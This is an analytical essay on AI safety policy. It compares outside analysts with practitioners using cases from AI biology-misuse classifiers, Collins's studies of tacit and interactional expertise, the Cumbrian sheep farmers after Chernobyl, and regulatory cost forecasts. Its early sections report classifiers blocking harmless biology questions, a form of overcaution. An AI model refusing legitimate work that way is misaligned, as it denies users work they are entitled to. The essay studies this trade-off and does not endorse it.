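# Practitioner knowledge and theoretical analysis in the design of AI safety policy

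## Analysts, practitioners and the safety measures they judge

AI safety policy consists of safety measures, which are the rules, procedures and technical safeguards that companies adopt, or that laws impose, to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers at universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations propose many of these measures, often without having deployed a model or run an operation of the kind they want to change. Sociologists of science and scholars of regulation have long asked how well outsiders can judge a practice, and what practitioners know that outsiders do not. AI companies, the governments that oversee them and the researchers who advise both now face the same questions.

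### Screening for biological misuse

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check whether a request or an answer falls into a guarded area. When a classifier flags a biology question, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August it released a narrower classifier, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

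An outside analyst can assess much of this measure, because its mechanism and the company's reasons are public and some of its errors can be measured. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed author, used Anthropic's coding tool to put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, while an older Claude model without the new classifier answered all 120. The test captures only one point in time, and exam questions are a poor sample of what users ask, but it showed that the early classifier could not distinguish high-school biology from virology.

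Published papers also give outsiders some evidence of how much computation a safety measure adds and how many queries it refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on an early version of the technique, reported 23.7% more computation per answer and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations tested. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers ran a successor on a month of live traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. They reported its computing overhead relative to the previous system, so that figure does not convert directly into a monetary cost. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for AI models, collects similar figures from several companies. It describes the 0.05% as a share of *harmless* queries, but the original counts all production queries. An outsider cannot tell how much that difference matters,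 because only someone who has looked through the refused queries knows how many were harmless.

Other gaps are larger. Anthropic's August announcement gives neither the absolute number of fallbacks nor the rate at which the narrower classifier misses dangerous requests. The company's staff also see behaviour that no single question reveals. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users who had disguised their location and the purpose of their work. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, a request that a legitimate virologist might also make. The concealment was the deciding factor, though Anthropic still could not establish whether the intent was benign. Outsiders learn of such episodes when the company chooses to describe them, as it did in *Detecting and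 countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Aggregate figures do not fill the gap. In January Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In July Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the following six months. These totals do not show whether misuse grew nearly eightfold, detection improved, or the company started banning a class of account it used to tolerate.

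### The measures that recur

Screening is one deployed safeguard, a control that acts on a service while people use it. Classifiers are the best-known kind, but *Exstill* also mentions probes that check the internal activity of Google DeepMind's Gemini models for signs of cyber misuse, and the monitoring OpenAI added to its Astra model to look for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says this monitoring uses significant computing power.

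Three other kinds of measure come up often. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Model evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it could help a novice produce a pathogen. In third-party assessment, outsiders run or check such tests. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit METR among organisations that have tested its models. In a newer variant, evaluators are embedded in the company for a period. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) focused on research into technical and non-technical risk management practices.

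These measures depend on one another. A framework cannot work well if the evaluations that trigger its safeguards are poor, or if nobody reads the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, noted among other obstacles that developers and regulators would still have to set up review processes and find enough capable reviewers. A soundly argued proposal can fail for lack of either.

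### Who counts as a practitioner

An analyst designs or assesses safety measures using arguments, models, documents and data, without having done the work involved. A practitioner builds, deploys, secures or operates the systems that a measure would govern, or has to carry out the measure. Whether someone is an analyst or a practitioner depends on the work in question. An engineer who trains classifiers is a practitioner in that work, but an analyst when she gives her opinion on how a ministry should license laboratories.

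Calls to "listen to practitioners" tend to conflate three groups who know different things. Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know their companies' traffic, infrastructure and release deadlines, but few of them have had to enforce a regulation.

Officials know what a department can draft and staff, and what a minister will read. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, a 2026 post by the organiser of a policy-writing competition, describes an official with 15 minutes for a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The organiser divides government decisions into eight stages, from identifying an issue to implementing a response, and argues that most AI safety work stops at the first two and avoids the hardest problems of implementation. The organiser is one person promoting a different way of working, but the criticism matches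 a common complaint.

Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries have run mature systems of hazard analysis and incident reporting, but for technologies other than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes from a structured literature review that emerging AI safety practices are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. People trained in the older frameworks are well placed to notice that. The same review points to a lack of stable scientific consensus in a fast-changing field, so a method from nuclear power may not work for AI without changes. A practitioner's approval of a proposal therefore means little unless we know who gave it and which point it covers.

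### Knowledge that stays out of documents

A company could write down and release some of what its operators know if it chose to. Tacit knowledge, which a person shows in doing a task but cannot fully put into words, is harder to obtain. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who held that no body of explicit statements could account for how science makes discoveries. Delaney (1998), in *Knowledge, tacit*, sums up Polanyi's position as "we know much more than we can tell".

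The best-known empirical case for the idea is the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed members of the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one.

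Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one cause of failure. A circuit diagram does not show where to put a large, heavy capacitor, so people who worked from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (a tendency to resist changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

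The 1974 study is more complicated than the lesson people usually draw from it, because some of the missing knowledge was information that scientists had withheld. They admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove the achievement but never enough for others to repeat it. AI companies presumably hold both withheld information, which they could disclose, and tacit knowledge, which others would need to learn through contact with the people who have it.

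The experienced laboratories could make the laser work, but they also misunderstood what it required. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the parts, and Collins reckoned that better cooperation could have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another laboratory filed the electrodes roughly from templates, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

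Collins claimed only that nobody he had met had built the laser from publications, not that it was impossible. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) added a second case from physics, in which Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. Applying either result to AI policy is an inference with an obvious gap. These physicists had to make something work, while an analyst has only to judge whether others can, which may take less. Collins later argued that people can acquire "interactional expertise", the ability to judge a field's work competently without doing it.

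### Which judgements depend on practice

People judging a proposed measure can easily confuse its cost, its feasibility and its other effects. For biology screening, the costs include computation, staff time and lost customers. Feasibility depends on whether a classifier can separate vaccine research from weapons research, and on whether a company can vet enough laboratories. Anthropic lets some users past its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. Doing this for thousands of applicants would be slow.

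Safety measures can have side effects that few people would expect. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that git commit hashes, the strings of characters that label versions of computer code, can set off the filters. Other side effects are easier to predict but still hard to estimate. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, written by someone designing a vaccine against Lassa fever, asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work to prevent disease. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Practitioners deal with cost, feasibility and side effects in their regular work, and their experience most deserves to be heard on these matters.

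Staff who test a model and watch for misuse know part of what is needed to judge the size of the risk, but routine operation produces no record of catastrophes that have not happened. Anthropic relied on an assessment by the US intelligence agencies as evidence that hostile actors with biological ambitions exist.

Practical experience gives even less authority over how much risk to accept. The people who run a classifier can report roughly how many harmless and dangerous requests each setting blocks. But choosing a setting means weighing delayed medical research against a small chance of mass death, and most of the people who would bear either loss do not work for the company. The company also earns money from wider access. Anthropic presented its strict launch setting as a trade-off it had chosen, and a vaccine researcher with the same figures could reasonably have chosen differently. Collins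 told Physics Today that policymakers should listen to scientists more than to anyone else, even when the science is uncertain, but still described science as one check among several in a democracy.

### Evidence that people in the field see a gap

The most direct way to find out how much inexperience matters would be to have analysts and practitioners each predict the cost and effects of the same measures, then compare their predictions with what happened. For AI safety, the available evidence is mostly opinion about the field from people who work in it, and most of that concerns related complaints rather than inexperience itself.

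*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, nine worried about too much reliance on theoretical argument and eight said that the field was too insular. Two of the eight thought that people with computing and mathematics backgrounds undervalued other disciplines. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, arguing that researchers then had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Adam Gleave shared the main criticism but warned against swinging too far the other way. The interviewer cautioned that the sample was not representative and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many respondents criticised. The interviews are also old by the standards of this field, and the respondents were asking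 for more experiments, which are different from experience of running a service.

More recently, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They asked about research with human subjects, such as interviews, fieldwork and experiments on users. Respondents in every discipline valued such work more than they practised it, and blamed lack of time above all. Technical researchers preferred human over non-human methods less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups. One policy manager at a non-profit organisation told the team that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

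This is indirectly relevant, since interviews and fieldwork are among the ways an analyst could learn what operators know. An analyst reluctant to use them would have only documents to work from. But the survey did not ask whether respondents had ever operated anything, and about 71% of them worked in academia. Bo and colleagues also note that the people who agreed to interviews were probably already sympathetic to human research.

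## Whether a person can judge a practice without doing it

Analysts who interview operators or spend time with them hope to understand a practice without doing it. The best-known account of how far they can get comes from Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) wanted a reason to give some people's technical advice more weight than others', without claiming that scientists have special access to the truth. Governments often have to act before scientists agree, so they must choose their experts before anyone knows who was right.

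### From reading about a field to working in it

Collins and Evans started with their own field, the sociology of science. A sociologist begins studying a science with no expertise in it. After enough time among the scientists, she may acquire interactional expertise, which lets her hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse what they do. Contributory expertise would let her add to the science itself. In their 2007 book, *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans also described lower levels, including popular understanding, which comes from journalism and popular books, and primary source knowledge, which comes from the technical literature. A person can gain both of these by reading alone, but interactional expertise takes long conversation with specialists. On this scale, an analyst who has read every safety report the AI companies have published but seldom talks to their staff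 has primary source knowledge.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalled arguing that someone with only interactional expertise could make reasonable technical judgements. He pointed to peer reviewers and managers of technical projects, who are in much the same position. In 2002, he and Evans were more hesitant, suggesting that critics may be the best judges of art, since art exists to be looked at, but that in science the people who do the work may have the advantage.

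Collins and Evans also doubted that talk alone prepares a manager. A scientist on a gravitational-wave project had complained that after two years its manager still did not really know what detecting the waves involved. They proposed that such managers need "referred expertise", the experience of having contributed to a related field. They expected managers with this experience to do better than those without it, but did not test this. A bank's security engineer who moved into AI policy would have referred expertise, and so might understand what running a safeguard demands without having run one on an AI model.

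Collins acquired his interactional expertise among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space produced by violent astronomical events. He did eight interviews in 1972 and 14 more in 1975 and 1976, but *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea to a much deeper immersion that began in the mid-1990s. For about a decade, which is more time than most policy analysts could give one field, Collins went to nearly every conference and workshop the physicists held and spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. By then he could discuss the physics over lunch, though he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus.

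### The imitation game

To test the idea, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a specialist group puts open-ended questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The judge compares their answers and says who is genuine, or says they are unsure. The researchers may also send the dialogue to other judges from the same group. The pretender passes if the judges do no better than chance. A pass means little if the questions were too easy, so the researchers also ran games in which they expected the judges to catch the pretender.

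*Walking the Talk*, Collins and Evans's chapter in the 2007 book, covers experiments on colour blindness, perfect pitch and gravitational waves. In the first, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's summary that the colour-blind players were indistinguishable from people who see colour. Collins and Evans attributed this to a lifetime of hearing other people talk about colour.

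The contrasting case was perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. People who lack it seldom spend much time among those who have it, and judges could tell when they were pretending. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that, in general, people well socialised in a group's language passed as full members, while people without that experience did not. In another set of games, according to Collins, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people live among the sighted and hear them talk all the time, but few sighted people spend that much time among the blind.

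Collins took the gravitational-wave test himself, with results published in 2006. A physicist in the field emailed seven technical questions to him and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine more then read both sets of answers, knowing that one came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the test involved one pretender and seven questions, and the judges were free not to choose.

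Collins ran a more informative version of the exercise in 2015. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored the answers from a shuffled list, giving each between one and four points, for a maximum total of 32.

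| Who answered | Marks from 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. The astronomers and astrophysicists scored only slightly above the social scientists, although the best of the astronomers and astrophysicists had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers on them for review and policy committees. Scientific training in a neighbouring field evidently did not make up for a lack of long contact with the specialists. The numbers are again small, and Collins designed and reported a test of his own ability, but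 the gap between him and the astronomers is wide.

Collins also marked the papers himself, and found that his expertise had begun to fade. One question asked which sources of noise a detector would avoid by being built underground. He marked down the physicists' correct answers with some confidence because his own answer stressed disturbances from moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that small ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change after cutting back his contact with the field.

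### What a pass leaves open

Answering the 2015 questions required more than vocabulary. One was about how a tenfold increase in laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. A person who can predict the effect of such a design change has some grasp of how the parts of a system affect one another.

But the markers judged each answer by their own understanding, and nobody checked the answers against a detector. If a whole profession misjudges what a change will cost, an outsider who has learned from that profession will make the same mistake and pass the test. Cost estimates also require calculation, which Collins said he could not do. To test whether interactional experts can predict costs, a game would have to ask both players for figures, then wait and compare them with the outcome.

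*Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) calls the distinction between these two kinds of expertise a fruitful starting point, but finds substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in how Collins and Evans use it.

### Whether understanding needs a body

A longer-running objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1967 that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies to move about in and experience the world. If practical understanding depends on bodily experience, someone who has only talked about a skill does not fully understand it. The AI researcher Doug Lenat offered the counterexample of Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become entirely fluent through conversation. The philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could base her understanding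 on it.

Collins, who is also the source of this account of the dispute, answered that if so little bodily experience is enough, most of the learning must come from conversation. In a fuller reply, *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but maintains that an individual can learn the language without sharing that kind of body. The language of tennis would not exist if nobody could play, but since some people do, he thinks a non-player could in principle learn all the practical nuances of the game by talking to them.

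The qualifier "in principle" is important here, because the imitation games test only what people can put into answers. The dispute also continues. Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who later spent a year working with Dreyfus, has argued with a co-author for the importance of practice. Collins (2016) replied that much of their argument is an attempt to restore the status of old ideas. That may be true, but it does not show that the ideas are wrong.

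The disagreement matters most for policy where operators act on a sense that something is about to go wrong. On Dreyfus's view, an analyst who has never done the work will lack that sense, while Collins holds that she can acquire it from operators, but only if it comes up when they talk.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The standard case of experts overlooking practical knowledge began in May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers at first said the effects would be negligible. But on 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned moving or slaughtering sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

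Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks seemed long enough. In May the ministry had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete caesium fast enough to halve the concentration in their meat about every 12 days. A lamb at the measured level would therefore be under the limit in about a week, provided it ate no more caesium.

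The proviso failed because scientists had relied on research on lowland clay, which binds caesium and keeps it out of new grass. Upland soils are mostly acidic and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in them. Roots took it up, lambs ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions had initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, and the last of them ended in 2012, 26 years after the accident.

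The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria during these years. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes a different group of mistakes, about farming. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots where they could compare the sheep. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists carried on, but later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

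The farmers could have corrected the scientists' mistakes about farming but not those about soil, though accounts of the episode often confuse the two. Collins and Evans credited the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because they lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant. But Wynne found that there had been little or no monitoring of the high fells before 1986, so the farmers had no readings from which to learn how caesium behaved there. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, but that official advisers with a background in physics ignored them. Consulting the farmers would have saved the bentonite trial and prevented some bad advice about grazing, but a better forecast required specialists like these ecologists.

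The farmers were also quicker than outsiders to doubt official statements. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, which had kept secrets about a serious fire in 1957. Government scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' experience with the authorities had given them good reason for distrust, though some of their own theories, such as one about steam from the cooling towers, were based on little more than the location of the hot spots.

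The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming and the scientists had it in radiation. Collins and Evans concluded from the case that combining the two required only one side to understand the other's language, and that the scientists should have learned the farmers' language. Failing that, someone fluent in both, such as a sympathetic scientist from an environmental group, should have spoken for the farmers.

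In 1997 radiation specialists held extended discussions with farmers and other interested parties about alternatives to the controls, including clean feed, improved pasture and doses of Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the uptake of caesium in the gut. According to Nisbet, who co-wrote the resulting study, farmers or others rejected many of the options as harmful to the landscape, poor value or impractical on a large scale. The discussions exposed unworkable ideas before anyone tried to impose them, but the restrictions ended only after surveys in 2010 and 2011 let specialists calculate the actual risk to consumers. The most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the reference level of 1.

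### Who decides what counts as technical

Wynne did not accept how Collins and Evans used his work. In the 1992 paper, he had argued that people judge scientific advice by their relationship with the institutions that give it, and that the farmers felt officials were attacking their identity as specialists. Wynne (2008) lists Collins and Evans among critics who share "important misconceptions" about his position. He asks whether such disputes are about knowledge at all, or about public concerns and meanings that experts have failed to recognise.

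Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, raised a related objection in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), a direct reply to the 2002 paper. She argued that the public takes part in technical decisions not only to add expertise but also to hold experts to account and challenge how they frame a problem. In her view, institutions and political culture help determine who counts as an expert, so nobody can neutrally separate the technical questions from the political ones before the argument starts.

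Collins and Evans had anticipated part of this. In their scheme, everyone with a stake in a decision keeps political rights, while expertise gives a separate right to contribute on technical points. Scientists outside their specialism have only the political rights. Looking back on the paper, Collins and Evans say their theory opposes both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. But in 2002 they admitted that they had almost nothing to say about how to decide which fields are relevant to a question, and Jasanoff's objection bears on that choice.

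Anyone who lists the drawbacks of an AI safeguard has to choose which ones to include. An engineer may count computation and lost customers, while a vaccine researcher would add delayed treatments. An analyst who has learned to talk like the engineer may assess the engineer's concerns more accurately but forget about the delayed treatments.

### The certainty trough

Distance from a field affects confidence as well as knowledge. Sociologists of science say that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people outside a field tend to be more certain of its findings than the specialists are. Collins and Evans give two explanations. First, specialists in a dispute keep hearing one another's objections, so they are slow to become certain, while scientists just outside the field rely on condensed accounts that omit those objections. Second, people who have to act must choose between yes and no,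 so small doubts are of no use to them.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a more complicated pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. People closely involved in producing knowledge about the missiles' accuracy were aware of its weaknesses. Those committed to the missiles, but not involved in producing that knowledge, had the fewest doubts. People hostile to the programme or committed to a rival weapon were more uncertain. MacKenzie used the term "certainty trough" for this dip in uncertainty at a middle distance from the technology's making.

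The evidence for MacKenzie's certainty trough is thin. He sketched the curve from a pattern he saw in one field and did not measure anyone's certainty on a scale. Myanna Lahsen compared it with climate modelling, using participant observation and interviews with modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She had trouble placing people on the curve because several sites help to produce each model and the line between producers and users is blurred. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. The trough may still describe a common tendency, but it cannot be used to predict how confident a particular person will be, still less to judge whether that confidence is justified.

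If the tendency holds in AI, the most overconfident people will be those who rely on a test without running it. They might include an official who cites a developer's evaluation results, or a researcher whose proposal assumes that such evaluations work. Asking the people who run the tests what worries them would be an easy precaution.

### What conversation can teach an AI policy analyst

These studies concern physics, farming and weapons, so applying them to AI policy is an inference. They suggest that analysts could learn some of what they lack in a single conversation. Any hill farmer could have told the ministry about the shortage of valley grass. An engineer could probably say just as quickly that nobody will have time to read a proposed evaluation report before a model's release. But it is hard to know what to ask, because practitioners seldom mention what everyone around them takes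 for granted. An analyst who talks to operators for months has more chances to hear it, and should become better at noticing the steps a proposal leaves out.

Sustained contact should also teach her whose claims to discount. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking his earlier, disputed gravitational-wave detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked other scientists about the paper and found that none of them had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that specialists ignored it, though to an outsider it looked like work that could win a Nobel prize. AI research presumably has similar cases, such as tests that outsiders cite but developers no longer take seriously.

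Collins found this sort of knowledge the hardest to keep up. When the first confirmed gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he counted 45 people in the emails he had saved from the first two days, and roughly knew only 20 of them. He reckoned he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could fill technical gaps with a short conversation, but learning people's abilities and biases takes years. In AI, where methods and staff change quickly, an analyst's understanding may go out of date sooner than his did.

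People need data to know quantities such as how often a classifier will refuse queries. Anthropic's researchers learned this rate for their newer classifier only by running it on real traffic. Before then, an engineer could only have guessed the rate, and an analyst who had learned from the engineer would have repeated the guess.

When nobody has relevant experience, only a trial will help. The farmers knew their sheep and the ministry's scientists knew how caesium behaved in clay, but the ministry learned how it behaved in peat only after readings had stayed high for two years. Practitioners are in a similar position with a rule that no AI company has yet followed. They know the conditions in which it will apply, but not how staff, customers and attackers will respond to it.

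In the 2015 test, the social scientists with no connection to the field gave similar scores to the specialists (19 points), Collins (20) and the astronomers (17). An official who relies on analysts but has no background in AI would probably find it just as hard to tell an analyst who knows the work from one who has only read about it. How accurate each analyst's past predictions were would be a better guide than how well the analyst talks.

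## Estimating what a safety measure costs

Few people have checked predictions about AI safety measures against outcomes, but economists have done so for environmental and workplace rules since about 1980. They compare an estimate of a rule's cost made before it takes effect (ex ante) with one based on what happened afterwards (ex post). The comparison works only if both estimates cover the same costs, and an AI safety measure has several kinds of cost.

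### The parts of the cost

Computing is the easiest part to quantify. If company accounts or investor documents show what a developer spends on answering users, an analyst can multiply that figure by a safeguard's published overhead. But the main constraint may be the supply of chips rather than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When chips are short, a safeguard takes them from other work, and outsiders do not know which work is reduced.

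To estimate staff costs, an analyst can list the tasks a rule creates and look up salaries, but has to ask the company how long the tasks take. The cost of delay is harder to estimate, because outsiders rarely know when a company had planned to release a model. Anthropic's account of the delay it avoided with Fable 5 was an exception.

| Part of the cost | What an analyst can use | What only the operator knows |
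|---|---|---|
| Computing | Published overheads, company accounts | Share of traffic screened, other uses for the chips |
| Staff | Salary data, tasks listed in the rule | Hours spent, projects that lost people |
| Delay | Actual release dates | Planned dates, other causes of delay |
| Lost use | Refusal tests, published refusal rates | Customers who cut back or left after refusals |
| Compliance paperwork | Text of the rule, auditors' price lists | How much of the required documentation already exists |

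Official estimates tend to cover the costs that are invoiced. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that US agencies routinely counted equipment and running costs. The agencies rarely counted the government's own monitoring and enforcement, and did not count diverted management attention or disrupted production, mainly because they had no credible data. An estimate for an AI safety measure could easily leave out similar costs, such as the days senior researchers spend arguing over whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff at the company may not have a figure for these costs either, but they would know whether leaving them out mattered.

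### Forecasts compared with outcomes

The 1999 paper mainly compared forecasts with outcomes for 25 rules, most of them from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In the journal version, which covers 28 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) report that the agencies overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

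In the 1999 paper, Harrington and colleagues separately judged forecasts of how much pollution or exposure a rule would prevent, what each unit of reduction would cost, and the total cost. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's own error bounds.

| Forecast of | Accurate | Too high | Too low | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of reduction | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
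| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The EPA and OSHA together overestimated unit costs six times and underestimated them six times. Overestimates were more common overall because state and foreign agencies set unit costs too high in six of seven cases. Several of those cases used economic incentives such as tradable permits or road tolls, a type of rule for which agencies consistently overestimated costs. The federal agencies estimated the cost of each reduction reasonably well, but often expected a rule to achieve more reductions than it did.

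A forecast of total cost can also be accurate when the estimates behind it are wrong. Harrington and colleagues imagine a rule for 100 factories that each emit 100 units of pollution a day and must cut this to 25, at $200,000 per factory. The forecast is $20 million for a reduction of 7,500 units, or about $2,670 per unit. Suppose there turn out to be 200 factories, each emitting 50 units and paying $100,000 to reach 25. The total cost is still $20 million, but pollution falls by only 5,000 units, at $4,000 per unit. A forecast of total spending on AI evaluations could also be accurate if twice as many models needed testing at half the expected cost per model.

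### Why the forecasts missed

Innovation is the best-known reason that cost estimates turn out too high. Analysts costing the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide from US power stations assumed that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, would remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide. They removed about 95%. Operators also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture containing 40% low-sulphur coal, when the analysts had expected 5%. Similarly, when analysts first costed a phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, in 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making the compound that would replace them in most new American car air conditioners from 1991.

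People can sometimes reduce the cost of a safety measure without new technology. When American officials were considering a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle, an estimate implied that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers found ways to protect their herds and destroyed three cows.

Other rules cost less than expected because companies did not fully comply. Steel producers spent far less on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens than the agency had forecast, mainly for this reason. Employers met OSHA's lead standard largely with protective gear, not the engineering controls assumed in the agency's estimate, and the air in their plants still contained very high levels of lead years later. In both cases OSHA had underestimated the unit cost, and the real expense pushed companies towards cheaper responses, which kept the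 total below the forecast. If an AI safety rule turned out cheap, someone would have to inspect what developers had done before crediting them with a better safeguard.

Analysts also have to guess what would have happened without the rule. The sulphur dioxide forecasts left out about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have brought anyway. The same problem arises with any AI rule that requires developers to do what they already do, since its extra cost depends on whether they would have continued voluntarily.

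The way agencies make rules also pushes cost estimates up. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before adopting it without updating the estimate, and sometimes deliberately estimate the maximum cost so that the rule will survive a court challenge. Companies quickly complain about an estimate that is much too low, but nobody has the same incentive to correct one that is too high.

Innovation can make a rule cheaper to follow than industry predicted, but it takes time. When industry warns of ruinous costs and wins a postponement, its engineers have time to find a cheaper way to comply, and the original warning then looks false. Harrington and colleagues think the cost might have been close to the prediction if the rule had applied at once. Costs are therefore less likely to fall in time when deadlines are short, which matters for AI because developers often release models within months of one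 another.

### Doubts about the samples

Other surveys also found a tendency to overestimate costs, though it was sometimes weaker. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys, including the one by Harrington and colleagues and several older ones. In a 2005 survey of 40 rules, the White House budget office found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 roughly accurate forecasts. A British study of eight rules found five overestimates and two underestimates. The forecast costs of eight Dutch rules totalled just over €12 billion, only 13% above the later figure. Researchers credited this accuracy to unusually good statistics.

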